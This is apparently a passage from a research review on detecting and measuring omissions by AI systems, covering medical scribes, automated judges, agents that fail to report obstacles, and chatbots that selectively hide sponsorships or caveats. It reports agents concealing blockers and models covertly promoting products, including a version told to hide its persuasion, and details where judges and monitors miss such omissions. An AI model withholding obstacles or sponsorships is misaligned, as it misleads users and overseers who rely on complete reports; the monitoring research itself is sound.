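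*No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which uses a panel of models to score harm in medical answers, cites a study by Nasser that found almost no agreement between model judges on absolute scores, even though each judge was highly consistent with itself. This is another reason to keep the judge model fixed during monitoring.

### Omissions in clinical notes

Most of the evidence concerns AI scribes, because a transcript shows what the note could have contained. In three audits, by teams led by Biro, Anderson and Kernberg, omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of all errors. In a fourth study, led by Taylor, doctors checked AI drafts of their own notes. The table compares the figures with those Fox and colleagues report from the 2026 census.

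| Study | What was checked | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Two scribe products | 83% and 54% of errors |
| Anderson and colleagues | Five scribe products | 76.3% of errors |
| Kernberg and colleagues | ChatGPT-4, given transcripts | 86.3% of errors |
| Fox and colleagues | Three scribe products | 23.1% of verified findings |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 notes from real clinics | In 18% of notes |
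| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes from the same three products | In 15.4% of notes |

How often omissions occur depends on the total number of errors as well as the share that are omissions. Kernberg's team counted 23.6 errors per case, which implies about 20 omissions in each. If a scribe made one error in every ten notes and 86 percent of those errors were omissions, fewer than one note in ten would contain an omission. Kernberg's figures describe a model that OpenAI replaced long ago. The census is more recent, with notes from June and August 2026, but the companies gave no version numbers for their products.

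In the census, 31.3 percent of notes had at least one verified failure. These failures included invented names, wrong doses and records of physical examinations that never took place. Only about half of the notes with failures had a verified omission. Some omissions were serious. In one consultation, the patient answered the doctor's question about allergies, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status.

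To produce these figures, a model searched every note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Two models from different families then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. Only 618 findings remained, and some of those are duplicates.

The reviewers upheld 6.1 percent of the 1,284 candidates from the search for omissions, compared with 24.6 percent of those from the search for fabricated content. Reviewers can check an invented fact against the transcript, but to judge an omission they have to decide whether the missing fact belonged in the note. One of the two reviewing models later re-examined 40 of the rejected omissions, so it was partly checking its own verdicts. It said that 17 were rejected because the fact was immaterial and 9 because it was not required in that kind of note. The low rate therefore depends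 heavily on what the reviewers considered important.

Fox and colleagues measured how much the review standard affects the count. They had the same model review 1,295 candidates from 115 notes under two sets of instructions. Under the first, the model was to reject a candidate if it could defensibly do so. Under the second, it was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if minor. Upheld findings rose from 121 under the first set to 1,023 under the second. The published shares imply that the omissions among them rose from about 27 to nearly 290.

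The strict count is probably too low. Two clinicians upheld 32 of the 33 verified findings they examined, but they also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates mixed in among them to be genuine. Those 13 were drawn from candidates the reviewers had rated important. The share of notes with a material omission could therefore be well above 15.4 percent, but still far below the lenient result, because the lenient standard counts many gaps that fail the materiality test.

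The consultations were simulated, recorded with actors or written for research, and the study had no doctor-written notes for comparison. Fox and colleagues, in their work on judges, did compare 53 doctor-written notes with the transcripts, and found 574 missing facts of varying importance, about 11 per note. They used a different standard from the study's, so their count doesn't show whether the scribes omit more than doctors do.

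### Summaries of scientific papers

Models can also omit caveats when they summarise research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, looking for conclusions broader than the study supported. Such conclusions can result when a summary leaves out details that limit a finding. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases. Most of the ten models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

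These figures are not rates of omitted caveats, because a summary can overgeneralise without leaving out a separate caveat, for example by turning "reduced symptoms in these patients" into "reduces symptoms". Some of the lost detail would also fail the materiality test. A reader who wants the gist of a psychology study may not need to know that the volunteers were students, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know that a trial excluded people over 65. Developers have since replaced the models named in the paper, so the trend towards broader claims may not have continued.

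### Medical answers

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) measures harm from missing advice as well as from bad advice, because counting only harmful statements would favour a chatbot that never recommends anything. It includes a "do nothing" option to show how harmful inaction would be. Its cases come from real questions that doctors sent to specialists at a teaching hospital. According to *No-Harm-Jury*, NOHARM found potential for severe harm in up to 24.6 percent of cases across 20 language models and four clinical tools. This upper figure combines both kinds of harm, so it does not show how often answers left out a vital warning. The benchmark also predates today's leading models.

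*IatroBench* (2026) scores the answers of six models separately for the two kinds of harm. These are the scores for four of the models, where higher means more harm.

| Model | Harm from what the answer left out | Harm from what it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.28 | 0.60 |

A test of harmful statements alone would have ranked GPT-5.2 above Claude Opus, even though GPT-5.2's answers did more harm through omission. Mistral Large scored almost as well as Opus on omission but nearly four times as badly on harmful statements. One reason for caution is that Opus also scored the answers, and its own received the best omission score.

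The benchmark's main hypothesis, that every model's average omission harm would be above zero, is easy to meet because a few incomplete answers are enough. In the preregistered analysis, which excluded empty answers, the result was statistically significant for five of the six models but not for GPT-5.2. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral have since released newer models.

### Agents that do not report obstacles

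The most recent evidence concerns agents. In two tests described in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both November 2026 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They performed about as well as the older model on most of the company's other alignment tests, as Mowshowitz also notes. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses the heading "Blocker Deception", which fits these omissions better than most missing warnings because the agent has encountered the obstacle, whereas a chatbot that doesn't mention a drug interaction may not know about it.

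OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. The omission rate therefore depends on the product as well as the model, and another company's agent built on GPT-6.2 could have a higher rate if it lacks similar instructions.

Here too, an omission counts only if it is material. If a command works on an agent's third try, the user does not need to hear about the first two. A monitor should look for obstacles that remained at the end, or that the agent avoided in a way that changed the result, such as by replacing a missing data file with invented numbers.

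The developer also has to choose a denominator. Suppose an older model meets a lasting obstacle in 300 of 1,000 tasks and fails to report 30 of them, while a newer, more capable model meets one in 150 of 1,000 tasks and fails to report 24. The newer model leaves a larger share of obstacles unreported (16 percent, compared with 10), but it gives a misleading report in a smaller share of all tasks (2.4 percent, compared with 3). A developer could therefore make either model look better by publishing only one of these rates.

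## Why do automated judges miss omissions, and what helps?

To count omissions, a developer needs a judge that can detect them. Language models are much better at detecting text that should not be there than text that is missing, even when they are given the complete version.

### Finding missing lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 language models two versions of the same text, the second missing about a tenth of the lines, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The score, out of 100, combines the share of missing lines that a model named with the share of the lines it named that were missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest with 71.2, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69.6, while GPT-4o scored 42.0.

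The models detected added lines much more reliably than missing ones. When the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems, the three models they tested scored about 99.5. When they deleted lines instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.5, Llama 4 Maverick 32.8 and GPT-4.1-mini 30.2. The comparison slightly favors insertions, because lines from *Harry Potter* stand out in an old poem. The models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a single missing caveat would be especially hard to detect.

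Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is *attention*, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on other parts of a text as it processes each word. Unlike an inserted line, a deleted line leaves no position in the text for the model to attend to. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had removed something. Claude's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3 and Llama's from 40.2 to 62.1. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also showed how many lines were missing and where.

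It isn't known how well current models detect omissions. In June 2026, the public leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still had the same 2025 models at the top, and nobody seems to have published scores for newer ones. Newer models may do far better, particularly if they can run code, since a short program can compare two texts perfectly. But Fu and colleagues warn that a model could do well on their test and still be poor at noticing omissions, because the test covers only deleted lines and gives the model the original text.

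The same imbalance appears when models review lists of correct answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, planted errors in such lists and found that models caught wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can check an added item directly, but finding a missing one requires working out what the list should have contained, which is the task the list's author got wrong.

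Models are also worse at writing such lists than at judging items one by one. Chen and colleagues showed models 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models scored between 0.60 and 0.77 (1 is perfect), depending on size, when they judged each word separately, but between 0.26 and 0.48 when they had to list all the matching words at once. Letting GPT-5.1 reason before answering cut the gap between its two scores from 0.26 to 0.01, but only where a simple rule defined the list, and no simple rule defines which warnings an answer about St John's wort needs.

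### Notes with one known error

The most detailed experiment on judges and omissions is Fox and colleagues' August 2026 study of AI-written clinical notes. They needed notes in which they knew exactly what was missing. They could not use doctors' own notes as the standard, because all 98 they audited differed from the transcript in some important way.

A model listed the facts in each transcript, other models audited the list, and the researchers used the audited list to repair the doctor's note. They then removed, added or changed one fact to make a flawed copy of the repaired note. They released 500 pairs and used 495 to compare judges. In 293 of those, the flawed note lacks a fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, and in the other 202 it contains an added or altered one.

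Removing a fact completely was hard. A panel of models rejected 55 of 126 attempts, mostly because the fact still appeared somewhere else or the note no longer read naturally. The omission pairs therefore fall into three groups. In 150 pairs the fact is gone entirely, in 86 a fragment remains, and in 57 a full restatement remains elsewhere in the note.

The researchers built eight judges from one GPT model by varying three choices. All of the judges checked whether the transcript supported everything in the note, and half also checked whether anything important was missing. Each judge gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and did so either once or eight times, with the eight results combined.

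### Comparing two notes and judging one

One way to test a judge is to have it rate both notes in a pair and count how often it rates the flawed one lower. Ties count as half, so guessing scores 0.5. The eight judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

Even 0.63 overstates how useful a judge would be in production, where there is only one answer and no complete version to compare it with. A developer that had the complete version could send that to the user instead. Judges should therefore be measured by their detection and false-alarm rates on single notes. Here are those rates for three of the eight judges.

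| What the judge did | Pairs: added or altered facts | Pairs: omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked support only, yes or no, once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Checked support and completeness, yes or no, eight times | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Checked support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The second judge detected the most omissions, but it also flagged almost a third of the complete notes. The third was best at comparing pairs, yet on single notes its detection rate was barely higher than its false-alarm rate.

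A judge can do better on pairs because the two notes differ only in the omission. Suppose complete notes score from 8 to 9.5 depending on style, and removing an allergy lowers a score by 0.2. The judge would order every pair correctly, but a single note that scored 8.6 could be either incomplete or just plainly written.

### Remedies that did not work

Most of the obvious remedies changed how often the judge flagged notes but did little to help it tell which ones were incomplete. Asking about completeness as well as support raised the paired score on omissions by about 0.05 on average, but false alarms rose along with detection. Replacing yes-or-no answers with scores also added about 0.05, but detection and false alarms both fell. Asking eight times instead of once added less than 0.04.

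Explicitly asking the judge to report omissions helped in one case. Fox and colleagues' company, Composo, already used a judge whose instructions included the line "Omissions are NOT errors". Detection fell slightly without that line, from 16.4 to 13.1 percent. Adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised detection to 25.6 percent, while false alarms stayed at 12.1 percent. Such an instruction is easy to add, but the judge still missed about three in four omissions.

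The researchers also tried GEPA, a program that tests a prompt on examples, has a model review the mistakes, rewrites the prompt and keeps the new version if it scores better. One rewritten prompt raised the paired score by 0.052 on the 20 consultations used to select it, but scored 0.023 below the original on 47 consultations that GEPA had not used. Another gained 0.004 on the unused consultations, far less than the ordinary variation between runs. A developer that tunes a judge's instructions should therefore keep some labelled answers out of the tuning entirely.

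### Listing the facts, then checking each one

A judge asked "Is anything missing?" has nothing to look up. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that replaces this kind of question with many specific ones, such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?", whose answers the judge can look up.

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the facts that the note should contain, about 39 per consultation. It never sees the note, so the note's gaps cannot influence the list.
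2. Another model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A judge checks whether each fact is in the note, and a second look tests the ones it calls absent.
4. A program flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The program GEPA produced a second version in an early run, a prompt telling the judge to list the transcript's facts first and then look for each one in the note. It did poorly because the test settings left the judge no room to reason. With a large reasoning allowance, the same prompt detected more omissions than the pipeline. The judge gave most complete notes 10 out of 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored lower. They ran the judge three times and used the majority verdict.

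| | Pipeline | List-first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Critical omissions detected | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| False alarms | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact, its grade and a quote from the transcript | A score below 10 |

The pipeline costs about ten times as much, but a person can check its flags in seconds, whereas checking a score of 9 means rereading the whole note.

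The list helps more when the judge gives a separate verdict on each fact. When the researchers added the list to an ordinary judge's prompt but still asked for one overall score, the paired score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler version of the pipeline, which judged each fact separately, reached 0.79 on the same notes. More reasoning also helps, but less than separate verdicts do. An ordinary judge reached 0.67 with a large reasoning allowance, and 0.70 with both the allowance and the list.

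Detection also depends on how a program combines the verdicts. Complete notes contained 95.3 percent of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission 92.9 percent, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes a note's share. With false alarms held at 2.1 percent, a threshold on that share detected 7.6 percent of omissions. Flagging any note with a critical fact judged absent detected 20.6 percent from the same verdicts.

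A list that is too long causes false alarms. A cruder method, which listed about 62 unaudited facts per consultation, flagged 98.7 percent of complete notes, since no real note records everything said. When the researchers set the pipeline to flag missing supporting facts as well as critical ones, detection rose to 59.0 percent and false alarms to 35.7 percent.

The pipeline also did poorly on added or altered facts, with a paired score of 0.66, because it looks for listed facts that are missing, and an invented dose can leave them all in place. A developer using it would need a separate judge for false statements. The list-first prompt scored 0.98 on these errors.

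### Facts that survive elsewhere

Neither version could detect omissions when the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. For example, the history might omit an allergy that the plan mentions as the reason the doctor avoided a drug. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 omissions of this kind, and the list-first prompt flagged four, or 7 percent, about the same as its false-alarm rate. In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the whole set, the remaining mention was under a different heading.

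These may not be omissions, since a doctor who reads the whole note can find the fact. But in a chatbot's answer, a warning that appears long after the advice it limits should not count, so a judge that searches the whole answer will pass some that should fail. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section of a note separately. For a chatbot, the judge could look for the warning only in the passage that gives the advice and the text before it.

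### What share of flags are correct?

A flag's usefulness depends on how common omissions are, as well as on the judge. Suppose 5 percent of answers omit an important caveat and the judges perform as they did on Fox and colleagues' notes. Among 10,000 answers, 500 have an omission and 9,500 do not.

| Judge | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct | Omissions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
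| Pipeline | 123 | 257 | 32% | 377 |
| List-first prompt | 185 | 589 | 24% | 315 |
| Best scoring judge of the eight | 42 | 618 | 6% | 458 |

Flags raised at random would be right 5 percent of the time, so the best scoring judge is almost worthless for finding omissions. With the pipeline, a reviewer would read about three flagged answers for each real omission, which is manageable. But all three judges miss most omissions, so an answer without a flag is only slightly less likely than average to have one.

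The 32 percent figure is uncertain because the pipeline's false-alarm rate is estimated from 112 complete notes, of which it wrongly flagged 3. The 95 percent interval for that rate runs from 0.9 to 7.6 percent. At the low end, 59 percent of the flags would be correct, and at the high end, 15 percent would be.

A small error in the false-alarm rate also distorts the corrected failure rate more when the judge is weak. If the pipeline's false-alarm rate is really 1.7 percent rather than 2.7, the same number of flags implies that 9 percent of answers have an omission, not 5. For the best-scoring judge, a one-point error in the same direction would move the estimate to 39 percent.

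The rates changed considerably when Fox and colleagues ran the three judges on 261 real notes by commercial scribes. In their earlier census, they had verified an omission in 87 of these notes and found nothing wrong with the other 174. The last column is again calculated as if 5 percent of notes had an omission.

| Judge, with its original threshold | Omissions detected | False alarms | Share of flags correct at 5% |
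|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% | 11% |
| List-first prompt | 85.1% | 44.2% | 9% |
| Best scoring judge of the eight | 29.9% | 9.8% | 14% |

On these figures, the ordinary judge's flags would be correct more often than flags from either of the two methods meant to replace it. Some of the false alarms are probably real omissions that the census missed, so the true share of correct flags is likely higher for each method. When the researchers reset the list-first prompt's threshold on the real notes, it detected 32.2 percent of omissions with a false-alarm rate of 5.2 percent. At those rates, 25 percent of its flags would be correct. The researchers did not reset the pipeline's threshold.

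The list-first prompt's false-alarm rate ranged from 30 to 71 percent across the three scribes, so a developer has to set the threshold using its own traffic, and probably separately for each product.

### How far can the study be trusted?

Fox and colleagues build commercial evaluation tools and designed the pipeline they recommend, but one of the judges that did badly was also their own product. They have published the prompts, the pairs and the judges' verdicts, so others can repeat most of the work. Others can't repeat the test on commercial notes because the text of those notes is withheld.

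A more serious concern is that the pipeline works much as the benchmark was built. Both use the same model to list the facts in a transcript, then compare those facts with the note. The researchers reply that the crude recipe with 62 facts, which used different prompts and a different model to list them, had a paired score of 0.80, within the range of the simpler pipeline's three runs. Their listing method also recovered 646 of 650 facts that people wrote down for consultations the team had invented.

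These replies make it unlikely that shared prompts or a shared model explain the result. But any method that lists transcript facts still has an advantage, because the benchmark defines an omission as a transcript fact missing from the note. The real notes are a better test. The pipeline flagged 45 notes that had a verified omission, and in 34 of them it named the same missing fact as the census, although a rough word match decided what counted as the same.

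A doctor also read ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten. The doctor co-wrote the paper, and no outside clinician has reviewed the judges' verdicts.

The ordinary judges' performance depends heavily on the model. With the same plain prompt asking for a score on support and completeness, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 19.9 percent of omissions with 2.1 percent false alarms, while the GPT model detected 4.7 percent with 5.7 percent false alarms. At 5 percent prevalence, a third of Gemini's flags would be correct, which is as good as the pipeline's result with the GPT model. The GPT model ran with its reasoning switched off, but Gemini could not, so some of the difference may come from reasoning rather than from the model.

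The pipeline with Gemini as its checker was only slightly better than Gemini with a plain prompt. On the same notes, the pipeline detected 22.1 percent of omissions and the plain prompt 16.5 percent, with false alarms at 2.1 percent for both. A developer should therefore try a strong judge with a plain prompt first, and use the pipeline mainly if they need flags that name the missing fact. Gemini was still much better at detecting added or altered facts than omissions, with paired scores of 0.96 for added or altered facts and 0.68 for omissions.

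In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) independently tested three judge models on chatbot answers to patients' questions. They measured how often a judge rated a complete answer above an incomplete one, where guessing would score 0.5. Excluding one circular test, the scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. Even with the judges' help, doctors would have had to read at least 90 percent of all the answers to catch 90 percent of the incomplete ones.

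In the same study, prompting mostly changed how readily a judge raised flags. When worked examples were added to one prompt, Meta's Llama 3.3 flagged 68 percent of incomplete answers, up from 27 percent, but its ability to tell complete from incomplete answers barely changed (0.65 before and 0.64 after). The study did not plant false statements, so it cannot confirm that judges find omissions harder to detect than errors. Its strongest judge was GPT-5 Mini, and today's models may do better.

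Unlike automated judges, people seem to miss omissions about as often as they miss errors. In a study led by Biro that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, and about the same share of the planted errors. The task was different, so the comparison with judges is loose. Still, the result suggests that human labels will miss many omissions too, which would probably make a judge's measured detection rate too high.

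### When there is no transcript

Listing what the output should contain and then checking for each item works on clinical notes because the transcript provides the items to list. The user's own document can provide them when checking for dropped limits, and the agent's log can when checking for unreported obstacles.

Open conversation provides no such source for identifying a missing warning. A model would have to write the list from the user's question and what it learned in training. The list will omit any warning the model has not learned, so the judge will not check for it. Using the same model to answer the question and write the list is especially risky, because it will tend to leave out the same things both times.

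DeLucia and colleagues tested automated judges with model-written checklists on 540 answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. The judges scored 0.50 to 0.51, no better than guessing. On a second set of questions, where doctors had written the checklists, they scored 0.85 to 0.93. This second test was circular because another model had used the same checklists to decide which answers were complete. The high scores show that models largely agree on whether an answer contains a listed item, which suggests that writing the list is the harder part.

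An automated judge can correctly mark an answer as incomplete but misidentify what is missing. When a judge and a doctor both marked an answer incomplete, the omissions they listed matched fully in only 24.6 percent of cases and were entirely different in 30.2 percent. In one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the doctor wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge flagged missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. GPT-5 Mini matched the omissions, so the percentages are approximate. Still, a developer that used the judge's flags to add missing warnings would often add the wrong ones.

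When judges look for omissions without a list to check against, the result depends on which model is judging. Liu and colleagues asked judges, all small open models, to identify missing information that could make a medical answer harmful. The average number of omissions they reported varied significantly with the combination of answering model and judge.

A list based on published guidance may be better than one written from memory. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that writes criteria from retrieved medical evidence. A judge using those criteria was better at telling a good answer from a nearly identical altered one, but still preferred the good answer in fewer than 40 percent of pairs.

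The list limits what the judge can find. If it contains the necessary warning in 60 percent of cases, and the judge detects 80 percent of the listed warnings that an answer omits, the judge will catch 48 percent of omissions. Unnecessary items add false alarms. If each of ten items on a list has an independent 3 percent chance of triggering a wrong flag on a sound answer, the judge will flag about 26 percent of sound answers.

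For now, it is safest to have specialists write the lists for a limited number of risky topics. A pharmacist could list the interactions that matter for common herbal remedies and state when each applies, so that the judge looks for the warning about the pill only if the user takes it or has not said what she takes. The developer could then delete one required warning from each of several hundred sound answers and count how many the judge flags. Real omissions are less clear-cut than these deletions, so the developer would also need pharmacists to read a random sample of real answers on those topics, including ones the judge passed.

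## How could a pattern of omission be found across many conversations?

Suppose a chatbot mentions drug interactions in 90 percent of its answers about most herbal remedies, but in only 60 percent of its answers about one company's products. A reader could defend any one of the incomplete answers as brief. The fault is the 30-percentage-point gap, which a developer can see only by comparing many answers.

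Users will not report a pattern of omission, because each user sees only their own answers. An automated judge trained on similar text may fail to notice what the chatbot leaves out. The methods below can reveal a pattern but seldom its cause, which could be a sponsor's instruction, a new line in the system prompt or a gap in the training data.

### Tracking required caveats

The developer can also find patterns of omission by using specialists' lists of required caveats to track each caveat's *inclusion rate*, the share of answers that include the caveat among those that should. This requires a filter to find the relevant conversations and a judge to check for one listed caveat at a time.

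The filter should use only the user's messages. If it also uses the answer and selects conversations that mention interactions, it will drop the answers that left them out.

Each caveat's inclusion rate needs to be tracked separately. If nine caveats stay at 90 percent and the tenth falls from 90 to 50, the average falls only to 86, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation.

Checking answers against a list reveals only the omissions its writers thought of. The list also stops working as a test if the developer trains the model to include the listed items, since the model may then improve only on those. Keeping part of the list from the training team would help reveal this. Model-written lists are prone to gaps. In 43,227 scored items from a live system, Chen and colleagues found about ten omissions for every wrong addition in model-written answer keys, though that count relied on automated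 judging.

### Estimating what the lists leave out

*Capture-recapture* gives a rough estimate of how many required facts nobody has listed. Ecologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population by checking how many of the animals marked in one catch turn up in the next. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) analyses a version that the mathematician George Pólya suggested for spelling mistakes.

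Suppose two people separately list the facts that answers about St John's wort should cover. One lists 40 and the other 30, with 24 facts on both lists. The second person found 24 of the first person's 40, or 60 percent. If she also found 60 percent of all the required facts, her 30 imply a total of 50:

total ≈ *a* × *b* / *c* = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Here *a* and *b* are the lengths of the lists and *c* is the number of shared facts. Together the lists contain 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different facts, so about four facts are probably missing from both. This estimate is imprecise because the numbers are small. The usual 95 percent interval for the total runs up to about 55, so the number missing from both could be anywhere from zero to nine.

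The formula assumes that the listers work independently, so a fact on one list is no more likely than any other fact to be on the second. Two language models with similar training break this assumption because the facts that are easy for one to find are also easy for the other. This increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. With 28 shared facts instead of 24, the formula gives a total of 43, and the models appear to have missed only one.

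Shared blind spots are worse, because they can't be detected from the counts. Suppose there are 60 required facts, and ten are so rare in the training data that neither model would list them. The models could produce lists of 40 and 30 with 24 in common. The estimate would still be 50, but the models would have missed 14 facts rather than four. A developer should therefore treat the estimate from two similar models as a minimum. Pairing a model with a pharmacist, or a pharmacist with a family doctor, would make the listers less alike.

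Unnecessary items instead raise the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem in ecology, where errors in reading genetic samples create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again. If each lister adds five unnecessary facts that the other does not, the formula gives 45 × 35 / 24, or about 66. A specialist should remove such items before anyone calculates the estimate.

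With three or more lists, the calculation can allow for some dependence between listers, but it must still assume something about the facts that appear on none of them. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) cites an attempt to count labelling errors by applying capture-recapture to several model judges. The intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count. The method is better for detecting that a list is incomplete than for estimating how many facts are missing.

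### Changing one detail at a time

To test for selective omission as well as sycophancy, a developer can use a *paired replay*, rerunning a conversation with only the brand, the user's country or the user's stated opinion changed. A judge then checks both answers for the same caveats.

Suppose the developer replays 1,000 questions about supplements, once naming brand A and once naming brand B.

| | Brand B answer has the warning | Brand B answer lacks it |
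|---|---|---|
| **Brand A answer has the warning** | 820 | 80 |
| **Brand A answer lacks it** | 30 | 70 |

A model's answers vary even when the question stays the same, so the 110 mismatched pairs are not in themselves evidence of bias. If the brand made no difference, each brand's answer should be the one missing the warning in about 55 pairs. The actual split, 80 for brand B and 30 for brand A, is far too uneven to be chance. Brand B's answers lack the warning 5 percentage points more often, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

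The judge's mistakes matter less when comparing two versions than when measuring a single rate, because most of them affect both versions equally. They will not cancel out if the judge treats the brands differently, so the developer should replace the brand names with a neutral word before judging.

Some differences between the versions are correct, because two brands may contain different doses and two countries may license a remedy for different uses. A specialist therefore has to decide in advance which features should make no difference. Paired replay also can't find a warning that the model leaves out for everyone, because the gap between the versions would then be zero.

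When a test varies who is asking, the version with no stated identity may not be neutral. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports 30,990 responses from six models to the same political questions, asked with no stated identity, as a progressive Democrat and as a conservative Republican. All six models leaned left when no identity was given, but this may partly reflect the kind of person the model infers is running the test. Comparing the answers given to the two stated identities is safer than treating the answers given without one as the model's true position.

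Judging political answers is also less reliable than checking for a drug warning. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three judge models rated the political positions of 100 answers, and their average ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.626. That paper reports shifts between versions rather than absolute positions, which limits the effect of a judge's own bias. Both papers measure an answer's stance, so to measure omission, a developer would have to replace the stance score with a list of facts or arguments that the answer should mention.

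### Sponsored products

The strongest evidence that models can omit selectively comes from shopping experiments. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books should have had about as many real drawbacks as the others.

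When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, it attached caveats, warnings or dampening language to the other books 55 percentage points more often. Any one of these caveats might have been fair, but the chatbot was biased in which books it attached them to. Of the people who used this version of the chatbot, 61.2 percent chose a sponsored book, compared with 22.4 percent of those who used the search engine.

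Another version of the chatbot had instructions to hide its persuasion. In that version, the gap in caveats fell from 55 points to 38, while the gap in perfunctory descriptions fell from 42 points to 8. A monitor that compared caveats would therefore have been much more likely to catch the hidden promotion than one that compared how lively the descriptions were.

Only 22.3 percent of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, as did 14.6 percent of those who used the concealed version. Chatbot users also rated the experience more highly than search engine users did.

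In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt encouraged the models to favour certain airlines, and the user asked to book a cheaper flight with a different airline. A judge then checked whether answers that mentioned the sponsored flight left out its price or the sponsorship. The rates below are averages over the user types and reasoning settings tested.

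| Model | Hid the price | Hid the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 98% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 24% | 69% |

Claude Opus 4.5 never omitted the price but almost always omitted the sponsorship, so its result depends on which omission a developer checks for. An accuracy check would have found nothing wrong with any model, because Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about either flight.

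Some models also hid the sponsorship from some users more often than from others. When using step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash hid it in 75 percent of answers to people with low-income jobs and 45 percent of answers to those with high-status jobs. Claude Opus 4.5 showed almost no difference. A single rate for all users would not reveal this kind of pattern.

It is less certain that a missing sponsorship notice is material, meaning that it changes what a user does. When Salvi and colleagues warned people about promotion and labelled the sponsored books, the share who chose one fell only from 61.2 to 55.5 percent, which was not statistically significant. A missing price is much more clearly material, since the sponsored flight cost about twice as much.

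Small errors in setting up the judge can ruin these measurements. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight experiments on 12 models. At first the judge's input included each model's private reasoning, where the phrase "Sponsoring Partners" often appeared, and the judge counted this as disclosure to the user. The measured rate of hidden sponsorship was 3 percent. When the input included only the text meant for the user, the rate averaged 72 percent for the ten open-weight models. A developer checking for omissions should give the judge only what the user could see.

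These experiments tested models that were instructed to promote something, so they don't show that advertising in current products has this effect. *LLMAdBench* (2026) cites OpenAI and Perplexity for an approach that leaves the answer unchanged and adds the advertisement as a separate item. A developer could check whether the separation works by replaying the same questions with advertising on and off and comparing the caveats in the answers.

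Commercial influence can also enter without any instruction from the developer. *Position: Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) argues that companies can plant promotional material in the reviews, forums and reference pages that models retrieve, and so affect which facts an answer includes. The developer would test for this by keeping the question the same and changing the retrieved pages.

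### Comparing models and versions

When there is no agreed list of facts that an answer should include, researchers can derive one from other models' answers. In the largest study to do this, *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025), the researchers analysed 156,486 answers from 14 models about 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages. Each prompt only asked the model to describe the person. The researchers used another model to record whether each description included claims that the person had supported or harmed human rights or development goals, or had committed international crimes. If at least 80 percent of the models mentioned such a claim, the researchers counted its absence from any other model's answer as an omission.

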